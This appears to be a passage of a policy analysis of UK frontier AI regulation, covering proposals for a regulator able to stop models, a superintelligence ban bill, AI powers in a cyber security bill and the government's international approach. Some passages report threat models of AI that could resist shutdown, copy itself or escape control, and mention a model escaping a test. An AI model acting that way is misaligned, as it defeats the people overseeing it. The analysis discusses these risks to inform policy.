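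Compensation does not help much after a disaster, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Parliament made nuclear site operators liable for accidents without proof of fault, and required them to have insurance or other funds to cover claims up to a limit. It could do the same for developers of the most dangerous AI models. Insurers would then have a reason to check developers' safeguards, although they might struggle to set premiums for events that have never happened.

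The tenth gap is in protection for whistleblowers. British law already protects workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety, and employment tribunals can award them compensation if their employer punishes them. An AI researcher might still be unsure whether a worrying test result qualifies, and has no frontier AI regulator to report it to. New statutory duties would help because breaches of them would clearly qualify. But the law would mainly protect staff working in Britain, so a researcher in San Francisco would still depend on American law.

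### Why AISI would make a poor regulator

The committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", and it wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and expert staff that AISI depends on. Both are reasons for a separate body to hold the power to stop models. A company's engineers will speak more freely to researchers who want to understand a problem than to officials who might fine them for it.

Britain separates these jobs in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates why aircraft crash, without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. An AI regulator could ask AISI for technical advice and make the legal decision itself. Separation would also prevent AISI from defending a model simply because AISI had approved it. The regulator could investigate AISI after an incident such as the one in July, when AISI's own test reached a real software project.

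The main drawback is that the regulator and AISI would compete for the same few experts. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. The regulator should therefore not build a second testing laboratory. It would need enough technical staff to question AISI's advice, along with lawyers and inspectors, who are easier to find.

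Many of the regulator's experts would have worked for the developers or might hope to. In her September letter, Onwurah complained about a similar problem at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep both positions, which Onwurah called "a clear conflict of interest". Any credible bill would therefore need rules on shareholdings and on moves between the regulator and developers.

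### What a British order could stop

A British regulator could not stop an American company from training a model in Texas or releasing it in the United States. The committee accepts that most of the firms developing advanced models are outside Britain's legal reach, so a regulator with a "power to stop" could usually only block the supply of a model in Britain.

Enforcing even that would take more than fines. The American message board 4chan refused to pay a £20,000 fine that Ofcom imposed in October 2025 under the Online Safety Act. The Act also lets Ofcom ask a court to make internet providers block a website or make payment companies stop serving it. An AI regulator could have similar powers over app stores and cloud companies. Large AI developers have more reason to obey than 4chan because they have offices and paying customers in Britain. Determined users could still reach a blocked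 model by connecting through another country.

The value of stopping supply depends on the danger. Taking a model off the British market protects most British patients from its harmful medical advice. But if the model can run cyberattacks, a criminal abroad can still use it against a British hospital. Stopping supply might even make things worse by taking the model away from the hospital's security team. The committee notes that using AI to find weaknesses protects services only if someone can identify the affected systems and fix them. For this kind of danger, giving approved defenders access makes more sense than a complete ban.

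Open-weight models further limit what an order can achieve. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates how far they trail the best closed models. If that gap persists, anyone may be able to download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. A successful order against a closed model would then give organisations a few months to repair weak systems, which could still prevent serious damage, but only if they used the time.

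An order to stop a model might have its largest effect outside Britain. If the regulator published good evidence that the model was dangerous, the developer might fix it everywhere, and American or European officials might act too. That would depend on how good AISI's testing is and whether Britain could share the results without helping attackers. The power would also work best if used rarely, since foreign governments would soon ignore a regulator that often stopped models over minor problems.

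### Whether legal access would cost AISI its voluntary access

The best argument against a statute is that AISI could lose valuable cooperation from developers. They may give it early versions of models, internal results and their engineers' time partly because it cannot punish them. If its findings could lead to an order, company lawyers might insist on handing over only what the law required. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI keeps Britain in touch with AI development in the United States and China but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

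Voluntary access is already insecure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that AISI's reliance on seeing models before release "has been under threat". A company that cooperates now may stop when its leadership changes or it falls behind a rival. A voluntary system also gives careful developers a reason to resent careless ones that save time by refusing tests, whereas a legal duty would apply to both.

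Parliament could reduce the risk that companies stop cooperating with AISI by limiting what it passes on to the regulator. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations recover from cyberattacks, has agreed not to give the Information Commissioner details of an incident without the affected organisation's consent. AISI could have a similar rule for ordinary research findings, with an exception for serious danger. The exception would have to be narrow enough for companies to trust the rule, but without it AISI could not tell the regulator about the models it most needed to stop.

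The statute could also leave voluntary agreements in place and let the regulator demand access only when those agreements failed. Most developers would probably prefer to keep negotiating the details with AISI, knowing that a refusal would lead to a formal order, so the power would be useful even if the regulator rarely used it.

A legal right to access would also be of little use if the US government blocked a model's export. According to MLex, the Commons science committee warned that recent US restrictions on advanced models showed that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies. A developer faced with a British demand for access and an American ban on providing it would almost certainly obey the ban. The regulator could then keep the model off the British market, but AISI would still not have access to it.

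### How developers and ministers have responded

Some developers support intervention. Byrne reports that Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was necessary. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its frontier law. But it is much easier for a company to support action in general than to agree that a foreign regulator may delay a product worth billions of pounds.

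The usual objection is that a cautious British regulator would leave the country waiting for models its competitors already had. Officials get more blame for a disaster they failed to prevent than for useful products that arrived late, so they may delay too much. A bill could limit this risk by covering only the most capable models, setting a short deadline for each decision and requiring the regulator to give reasons. If the regulator missed the deadline, the company could go ahead unless a minister intervened. Developers also have less to fear from a power to halt a model in an emergency than from a rule that every model needs approval.

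The incident reports, whistleblower protections and clear route to compensation in the committee's plan would be worth having even if the power to stop models proved weak. Some critics think the UK market is too small for any of the plan to matter. It is too small to decide how American companies train their models, but Britain can benefit from these measures without controlling the whole industry.

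Ministers have been slower to take a position. In October Breese described the government as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. A formal response to the committee would normally be due by 18 January 2027. The closest thing to an answer came on 30 November, when Burnham set out principles that included transparency about risks, rapid incident reporting and independent verification. Byrne said they echoed much of the report. But Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation, and they did not commit the government to a bill or to a regulator that could stop a model.

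### The opening in 2027

The committee sees Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 as a "window of opportunity" for international leadership. Alongside its report, it asked for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security that year. This would be a new agreement, closer in subject to the Manchester Compact than to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention.

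*Guardrails for growth* does not suggest waiting for that convention before acting at home. It deals mainly with domestic measures for the short and medium term, and proposes pursuing international cooperation at the same time. This is the right combination, given the limits of an order from a British regulator. Domestic law can require reports and protect British customers, but only an agreement that includes the United States and China could control most frontier AI training.

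The committee also hopes that Britain can export AI assurance (the testing and checking of AI systems) and gain influence as other countries adopt its methods. AISI gives that hope some credibility. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. A domestic law could add to that influence by showing how a government turns a test result into a decision, which AISI's voluntary work cannot do.

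However, a frontier bill introduced early in 2027 might still be going through Parliament for much of the presidency, so ministers would probably have a draft to show other governments before they had a working regulator. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also warns that British leadership needs the United States and China on board. A bill could make British proposals more detailed and credible, but it would give neither country much reason to accept limits that it believed would help the other.

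## A UK ban on superintelligence as a step toward a treaty

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban superintelligence in the UK and make ministers seek a worldwide ban. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything, and nobody has built it yet. The bill would forbid this kind of AI altogether, whereas the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator that could stop dangerous models one at a time.

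The campaign group ControlAI drew up the Bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls the domestic ban "a first step toward an international agreement". Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law but does not secure time for a later debate.

### What the Bill would forbid

ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The bill would therefore allow an AI that outperformed every scientist in the world but lacked this ability.

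Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system would commit a crime. So would anyone who helped to develop one, or deliberately deployed or operated one. The Bill would also restrict "precursors", things that bring superintelligence closer. Ministers could add to the precursors in this table.

| Precursor | What it covers | What the Bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Make major suppliers record who uses it and why, and make all suppliers report suspected offences |
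| Skills | Cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, obtaining money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, all without real human direction | Make developers take precautions against material improvements, and make it a crime to seek them |
| Accelerants | AI research that AI systems largely direct themselves | Make it a crime |

Some of this would affect work that companies do now. AISI has warned that developers are using AI to build their next models. A company could avoid the offence of automating research if a person approved the goals and methods before each important stage. The draft sets no standard for that approval, so it might be enough for an engineer to click "yes" without reading them.

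People who built a superintelligence, or automated AI research in the way the Bill forbids, could go to prison for life. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The Home Secretary would enforce the law and could delegate the job to a public body. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres and test a company's models without letting the company observe the tests.

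The Home Secretary could also give a company an emergency direction to stop an activity for up to six months at a time. The Home Secretary could do this even if the company had broken no law, provided one of its models had a precursor skill at or near a level that threatened national security. This resembles the power to halt models that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants, except that a minister would hold it.

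The Home Secretary would also have to seek an international agreement that banned superintelligence and restricted its precursors, with inspections and ways to press other states to join. The draft requires Britain to host or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject at least once every six months. Ministers would report to Parliament every year, and the first report would have to set out the government's negotiating objectives. A statute cannot make other governments agree, but MPs could easily check whether the meetings had taken place.

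### Why supporters would start at home

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary, argues that Britain should ban superintelligence on its own soil, then build a coalition of states that want to ban it everywhere. Unlike a nuclear weapon, he argues, a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. No state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so all should in principle be able to agree on a ban.

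Sobel argues more modestly in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the Bill would make the government confront the danger before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, even if it may not deliver an international agreement on its own. Sobel quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, who said the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet. Within the industry, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

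If Browne is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, a country that built one would mainly hurt itself. Each country would then gain from banning superintelligence whatever the others did, and a treaty would be fairly easy to agree. But a government that thinks it might keep control sees a chance of decisive military advantage, and fears that a rival will build one first. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* accepts that the major military powers have this incentive, but argues that an arms race would endanger the countries leading it. Other governments will judge that argument by what they believe about the technology, and a British statute gives them little new evidence about it.

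Lawmakers elsewhere have taken up the idea. ControlAI is also active in Germany, Canada and the United States, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create an agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies that broke the law, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, thought the bill unlikely to succeed while Republicans held Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but Donald Trump could still veto it. Sanders proposed his bill before Britain had passed a ban, so it is not evidence that a British law would prompt others.

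### The letter and the government's refusal

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September, asking him to back the Bill and use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They called for "a coalition of the willing". The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

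Campaigners often cite a larger figure of 125 parliamentarians, but that figure counts the signatories of a different statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* explains that this statement called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI and recognised superintelligence as a security threat and an extinction risk. Someone could sign it and still prefer a regulator to a ban. The 70 or so who wrote to Burnham are about one in twenty members of the two Houses.

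The government had already rejected a ban on the day Sobel introduced the Bill, saying it was not the "right approach". But Figueiredo reported that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

Earlier in the year, ministers had explained their doubts about regulating superintelligence. In January, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In a debate three days later, the government replied that international collaboration was essential because many countries were developing AI (Parallel Parliament). Lord Leong added in February that ministers wanted to prevent fragmentation between countries, avoid stifling innovation and keep Britain competitive (Hansard).

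The difficulty of defining superintelligence is a serious objection to the Bill. Doubt about whether anyone can build it is a weaker objection, because a ban on superintelligence alone would burden no one if building it were impossible. The Bill's burden would come from its restrictions on precursors. The need for international collaboration is not an objection to the Bill, which would require ministers to seek it.

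Some opponents object on principle. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, hoped that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence, because inquiry and discovery are "deeply ingrained in the human psyche" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026)). But Parliament already limits research that could do great harm, including work on chemical weapons and human embryos. Human curiosity is a poor reason to reject such limits altogether, though it is a reason to keep them narrow.

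### Whether a ban would bite in Britain

A UK ban could affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The draft covers a project if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in the UK, so it could apply to a model that DeepMind designed in London and trained in an American data centre. Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, therefore exaggerated when she told Ahmed that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". Her claim makes it sound as if a ban would only rule out work that Britain was not going to do anyway.

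DeepMind could respond to a ban by moving its superintelligence research abroad. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, argues against an American ban on new data centres on the grounds that it would send AI companies to other countries. Moving a few hundred researchers from London to California would be easier than moving a data centre. Britain would lose their taxes and expertise, and the research would continue.

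Supporters can reply that Britain might one day have the means to build such a system. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI employee, that the company's early model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent would now cost about $73. If the cost of dangerous models fell in the same way, many more companies could afford to train one in Britain. A ban passed now would be in place before that happened, so ministers would not have to take on an established industry. That is a fair reason to ban superintelligence itself early, though a British ban would not remove the threat from systems built abroad.

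The draft bill would do very little about AI developed abroad, because a company commits no offence through activities it carries out wholly outside the UK. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues argued in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (2024) that a British law on frontier AI must have international scope, because developers are scattered around the world and their models cross borders easily. The draft does require the government to prepare and rehearse plans for a superintelligence built in another country. But it doesn't require a licence or safety check for foreign models sold in Britain, a gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's plan would address.

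The draft might also criminalise safety testing. It has no exemption for testing, and its main offences bind the Crown, meaning the government itself. If AISI ran an American model that met the definition of superintelligence, its staff could be committing an offence. Parliament could fix this with one clause.

### Drawing the line before the system exists

Supporters say Parliament has previously regulated a technology in advance. In Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer cites the Warnock committee's rule that researchers should not keep human embryos alive for more than 14 days. When the committee proposed the limit, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Parliament later put the rule into law, and many other countries adopted it.

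The 14-day embryo rule worked because days are easy to count. No comparable measurement exists for superintelligence. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, preferred a Google DeepMind scale that sorts AI into five levels by comparing it with human abilities (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026)). But a person can outscore almost everyone on a test without being able to threaten a government, and the same may be true of an AI system. Sobel and ControlAI have themselves used different definitions. The definition in ControlAI's earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covered only systems that act "autonomously", a word missing from the Bill's definition. Without that word, prosecutors might argue that a hacking tool counted as superintelligence because criminals could use it to cripple the police.

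The offences involving precursor skills are meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence, but they create a new problem because the same skills can also be useful. Suppose a London company trains a model to write better software and finds that it has also become much better at breaking into networks. The draft would presume that the company had created a substantial risk of superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently, but the company's lawyers would probably tell it to stop long before a trial. If the company had set out to improve the model's hacking, it would be no defence that it wanted to find and fix weaknesses in hospital systems.

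The American proposal faces a similar complaint. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the proposal would ban. Supporters could answer that this shows how close the danger is, but people must be able to tell in advance what a criminal law forbids, especially one that carries a possible life sentence. The UK draft leaves a good deal of this to regulations that ministers have yet to write. It would take effect three months after Royal Assent, giving them very little time to write the regulations well.

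Parliament could keep the emergency directions and drop most of the precursor offences. An official would then have to judge from test results whether a particular model threatened national security, but would not have to prove that anyone was on the way to building a superintelligence. This would also fit the narrower measures the government says it is exploring.

### Whether it would add to Britain's influence

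Britain has some standing to lead. It held the first AI safety summit and set up the first AI safety institute, and a supporter in the January debate said this gave it the "convening power" to seek a moratorium (Parallel Parliament). British diplomats would find it awkward to ask other countries for a ban that Britain itself lacked. However, Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and no treaty followed.

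Britain would give up almost nothing for now by banning only superintelligence, so the ban would impress few other governments. The precursor offences would be a more convincing sign of commitment because they could drive away research that Britain values. But Britain would be giving up that research whether or not any other country did the same. Leahy and Alfour support national bans on superintelligence but oppose unilateral limits on precursors in the United States, which they call "unilateral disarmament". They want international limits that start only once enough countries have joined.

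ControlAI could say that Britain is different because it has less military and economic power at stake. Even so, ControlAI's own principle suggests a better bill, which would ban superintelligence at once but apply the precursor offences only if other countries have similar laws.

The Bill could also damage Britain's relationship with developers. AISI depends on their cooperation, and AJ Bell cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If researchers faced life imprisonment under the law, companies might keep more of their work out of the country. American officials might refuse to attend meetings with the stated purpose of agreeing a ban they opposed. Supporters would answer that a weaker proposal might persuade everyone to attend but still leave companies free to build superintelligence. That is a good argument for keeping a ban as the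 long-term aim, but not every meeting has to start with that proposal.

### The human rights committee's narrower ban

Six days after Sobel introduced the Bill, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) proposed its own ban on some very powerful AI. The JCHR's ban would apply only to systems that risk very serious harm, for example by escaping human control, so a developer could try to show that its system did not pose that risk. Sobel's Bill would ban any system able to overpower the state, however well its developer controlled it, and following a voluntary safety code would be no defence.

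People who think reliable control is impossible will prefer Sobel's version, because a company under commercial pressure could otherwise persuade a regulator that its safeguards were good enough. The JCHR's version makes more sense if control might improve, since Parliament would not have to repeal the ban to allow a system that experts had come to consider safe. It would also be part of a wider law on companies that supply and use AI in Britain, so it could cover foreign systems that Sobel's Bill would miss. But the committee has not drafted the ban, and someone would still have to decide how much risk of losing control was too much.

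## Adding AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The human rights committee, the business committee and Alex Sobel all want new Acts. Ministers have instead tried to add some AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was already debating, by proposing a clause on 19 October 2026. In 2025, peers similarly tried to add copyright rules for AI developers to a bill already before Parliament, despite ministers' objections.

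### What the Bill does

The Bill updates 2018 regulations that require providers of essential services, such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, to protect their computer systems. It would also cover data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers" that regulators choose individually, as the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains. The version that ministers introduced in November 2025 set the threshold for most data centres at a capacity of one megawatt.

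An organisation would have 24 hours after discovering a serious incident to notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), data centres and IT providers would then have to identify the customers probably harmed by the incident and keep them informed. Organisations would also have to report serious breaches that had not yet disrupted a service. The original version of the Bill set the maximum fine at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

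The government would learn more about AI-enabled attacks through these duties, even without an AI clause. But a hospital may know that someone broke into its network without knowing whether the attacker used AI, and its report would contain little about how any AI model involved behaved.

### How AI entered the Bill

Ministers at first resisted widening the Bill. At second reading in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan defended its tight focus on essential services (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* (2026)). In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that organisations also report new kinds of failure involving machine learning, even if the damage was prevented. The minister declined, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026).

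Other members kept raising AI. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed "last-resort powers" for ministers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the digital services covered by the Bill included chatbots and large language models (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)). This basic question was still open in August, which shows how little the original Bill had to do with AI.

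The government's position changed in the autumn. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The minister was considering how the Bill could deal with "AI cyber and loss of control risks", including through reports of near misses, which was close to what Spencer had asked for eight months earlier.

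### The October clause

Ministers tabled the clause a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation (regulations that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

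*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reads the clause much more broadly. On this reading, ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers test their own models, and penalise those that refused. Part of the difference is between ministers' stated aims and the powers the clause would give them. Later ministers could use the same powers for other purposes, so Parliament should judge the clause mainly by what it allows.

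The clause could affect companies anywhere in the world, depending on whom they supply. Smith argues that if a British power company used an American model to monitor its network, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The same could apply if the power company used a product built on an open-weight model. The clause would probably not cover a developer whose customers were all film studios, however powerful its model.

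Open-weight models would be the hardest to deal with, because a developer may not know that a British power company has downloaded its model. Ministers would probably have to regulate the power company's use of the model rather than the developer.

Ministers could use the powers to support the AI Security Institute (AISI) and begin to fill two of the gaps the business committee identified, in access to models and in incident reporting. In October Narayan said that the government had worked with developers and American officials over several weeks to keep AISI's access to unreleased models, and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A legal power to require tests would give British officials another way to get access if such talks failed, provided the US government did not block the model's export.

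Much would depend on the regulations. A power company could not train its staff to report near misses until ministers had defined the term, and a developer would need to know whether inspectors could see a version of its model without safeguards. Both Houses can usually accept or reject regulations but not amend them, and they very rarely reject any.

Telecompaper also reports that the government would restrict international information sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would protect sensitive information about weaknesses in British systems, but it would exclude Japan, South Korea, India and China, all G20 members. If the Manchester Compact included a system for sharing AI incident reports, Britain might have to relax the restriction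 to participate fully.

### Powers to ban a supplier

Another set of government amendments, from August, covers technology suppliers in general but may matter as much for AI companies. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior minister could order companies in critical sectors, including health, energy, water and transport, to stop buying from a supplier on national security grounds. The minister could also restrict how they used the supplier's products, or make them disable or remove equipment already installed.

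Ministers based these powers on the ones they had used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 5G networks, but removed some safeguards. They would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, and could forbid the company that received the order from discussing it. They would have to publish a notice that an order existed, naming only the company that received it.

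Suppose AISI found that a popular AI model had a hidden flaw that let attackers take over any network it managed. A minister could order power and water companies to disconnect it, and secrecy might give them time to do so before criminals learned of the flaw. This would quickly protect essential services. But the developer could keep selling the model to shops, universities and the public, who might not hear about the danger.

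Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a supplier that did not know about an order could not challenge the evidence for it. In February, before ministers proposed these powers, Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine national security directions that ministers had redacted. The minister replied "Yes", but Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later after receiving a letter (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)). The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, would be a natural choice for this work. A clear duty in the Act to send it every secret order would be better than a minister's assurance.

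### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On Friday 27 November an attacker hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. Three days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools (*Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). Officials had taken services offline as a precaution, so people could not make new claims or update existing ones online, but regular payments continued. Burnham said there was no evidence so far that the attacker had taken personal data.

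Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may have come from organisations getting better at recognising such attacks, but they are unlikely to have improved enough in one month to explain all of it.

The Bill's rules would not have applied to the DWP, because they do not cover government departments. After the attack, ministers promised an amendment that would only commit them to review whether the rules should cover government services, according to the Prime Minister's Office. They also ordered an investigation into the attack and a rapid review of every department's defences.

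A statute covering government departments would add fixed deadlines and a regulator that did not answer to the department it was checking. The case for leaving them out is that ministers can already tell departments to improve their security. Narayan reported in October that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, without any new law. Fines would only move public money from one part of government to another, but a regulator could check departments against the deadlines without fining them.

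The attack is better evidence for stronger defences than for powers over AI developers. Investigators had not said which tools the attacker used. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no inspection of OpenAI or Anthropic would have prevented the attack.

### What the Bill would cover and what it would miss

The table applies the Bill to five possible events. The answers about AI developers depend on the regulations.

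| Event | What the Bill could do |
|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to attack a hospital | Require a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 |
| An AI system that manages a power company's network acts beyond its instructions | Require a report if the incident is serious, and perhaps let ministers inspect the developer |
| An attacker uses AI against a government department | Nothing yet, though ministers have promised a review |
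| A model escapes from a test in California without affecting British essential services | Probably nothing |
| Recruitment software unfairly rejects an applicant | Nothing |

The rejected applicant would get no explanation and no new way to complain, because the Bill protects computer systems, not people's rights. Parliament could not easily have added those rights, because amendments have to be relevant to a bill's subject. A cyber security bill therefore cannot become a general AI law.

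The Bill would also do little about most ways of losing control of AI. Narayan mentioned loss of control in October, but in the context of essential services. The Bill wouldn't cover a company that used AI to build its next model, or ran a dangerous model internally for months, unless the company also supplied certain British customers. It might not cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon either, because that could happen without involving a regulated network.

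The Bill has gaps even as a cyber security law. The House of Lords' National Resilience Committee found that it fell short of the standards the country needed and urged ministers to widen its scope (Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026)). In July Narayan had to write to MPs to explain why it left out the food sector (UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025)).

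The October clause covers developers according to who their customers are, not how powerful their models are, so it would be a stretch for ministers to say that it keeps Labour's 2024 promise to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. The announcement from Burnham's office on 30 November presented the Bill as protection against cyberattacks, and international agreement as the way to keep humans in control of AI.

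### Broad powers now or a full statute later

Smith mainly objects that ministers were seeking broad powers with hardly any scrutiny. They tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments in the Lords, so in Smith's view Monday 26 October was probably the only real chance to examine it. That is slightly overstated, because the Commons must agree to anything the Lords add, and MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. But neither House could examine the clause in committee. The Lords committee that checks whether bills give ministers too much power had reported in July, before ministers proposed either the supplier powers or the AI clause.

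A full statute would set out which companies had duties, what those duties were and how to appeal. Under a broad power, ministers would decide much of this later. That should worry people who want strict AI rules as well as companies that fear them, since a minister who dislikes regulation could leave the power unused for years. Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove a related power elsewhere in the Bill, one that would let ministers change the Act itself by regulations and so alter how Parliament scrutinises a code of practice (UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026)).

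Smith also fears that foreign developers will keep their models out of Britain, which needs them for cyber defence. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI statute, so the 7% must have other causes. The difference of four percentage points is a better guide to how many more releases stricter rules might delay or prevent, although EU data and competition laws may account for some of it.

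The argument for the clause is that it could become law sooner than a dedicated AI Bill. AISI's network tests showed how much models can improve in a few months, and a dedicated Bill introduced in January 2027 might not become law until the end of that year. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has been in development for more than five years, as Martin notes, and in Parliament for over a year. The Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, so the Bill could receive Royal Assent within weeks if the two Houses agree.

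The clause will save less time than those dates suggest, because ministers still have to consult industry and write the regulations. Companies may have no new AI duties until well into 2027, perhaps only a few months before a short AI Bill could have imposed them. Ministers could avoid some of this delay by publishing draft regulations as soon as the Bill passes. Even so, the clause is worth having to protect essential services from attack, because a gap of a few months could be harmful there and the government has not waited for other countries to agree on the issue.

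An expiry date would be a sensible compromise between speed and scrutiny. Parliament gave ministers broad powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 after a few days of debate, but most of those powers expired after two years. It may be too late to put a similar limit on the AI clause, because the two Houses can now normally change only the points on which they still disagree. Ministers could still write an expiry date into the regulations, which would force them to return to Parliament with either a full AI Bill or a good case for not having one.

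## The government's plan to seek international agreement first

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers some powers over AI in essential services. For the wider risks of frontier AI, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on principles first. He explained this plan on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair other Commons committees.

When the committee asked about a dedicated AI Bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's paraphrase of his answer. The article adds that the government has no timetable for a bill. Burnham hopes that G20 members will agree the Manchester Compact at their summit in November 2027. But he accepted that AI was advancing so quickly that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then. He also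 acknowledged that the cyber bill does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI.

According to this account, Burnham neither ruled out a bill nor said that Britain would wait for a treaty to take effect. Countries can agree on principles much faster than they can negotiate and ratify a treaty, so a British law could still follow fairly soon. But the government has not promised one, and the early "safeguards" could be voluntary steps by companies.

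Ten days earlier, ministers had given a different reason for not legislating. Their response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), published on 20 November, emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. If those regulators can cope, Britain does not need the JCHR's bill, whatever other countries do. The hope of an international agreement is a reason to delay a law on frontier AI, but it has little to do with how British employers use recruitment software.

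### The AI Security Institute's letter

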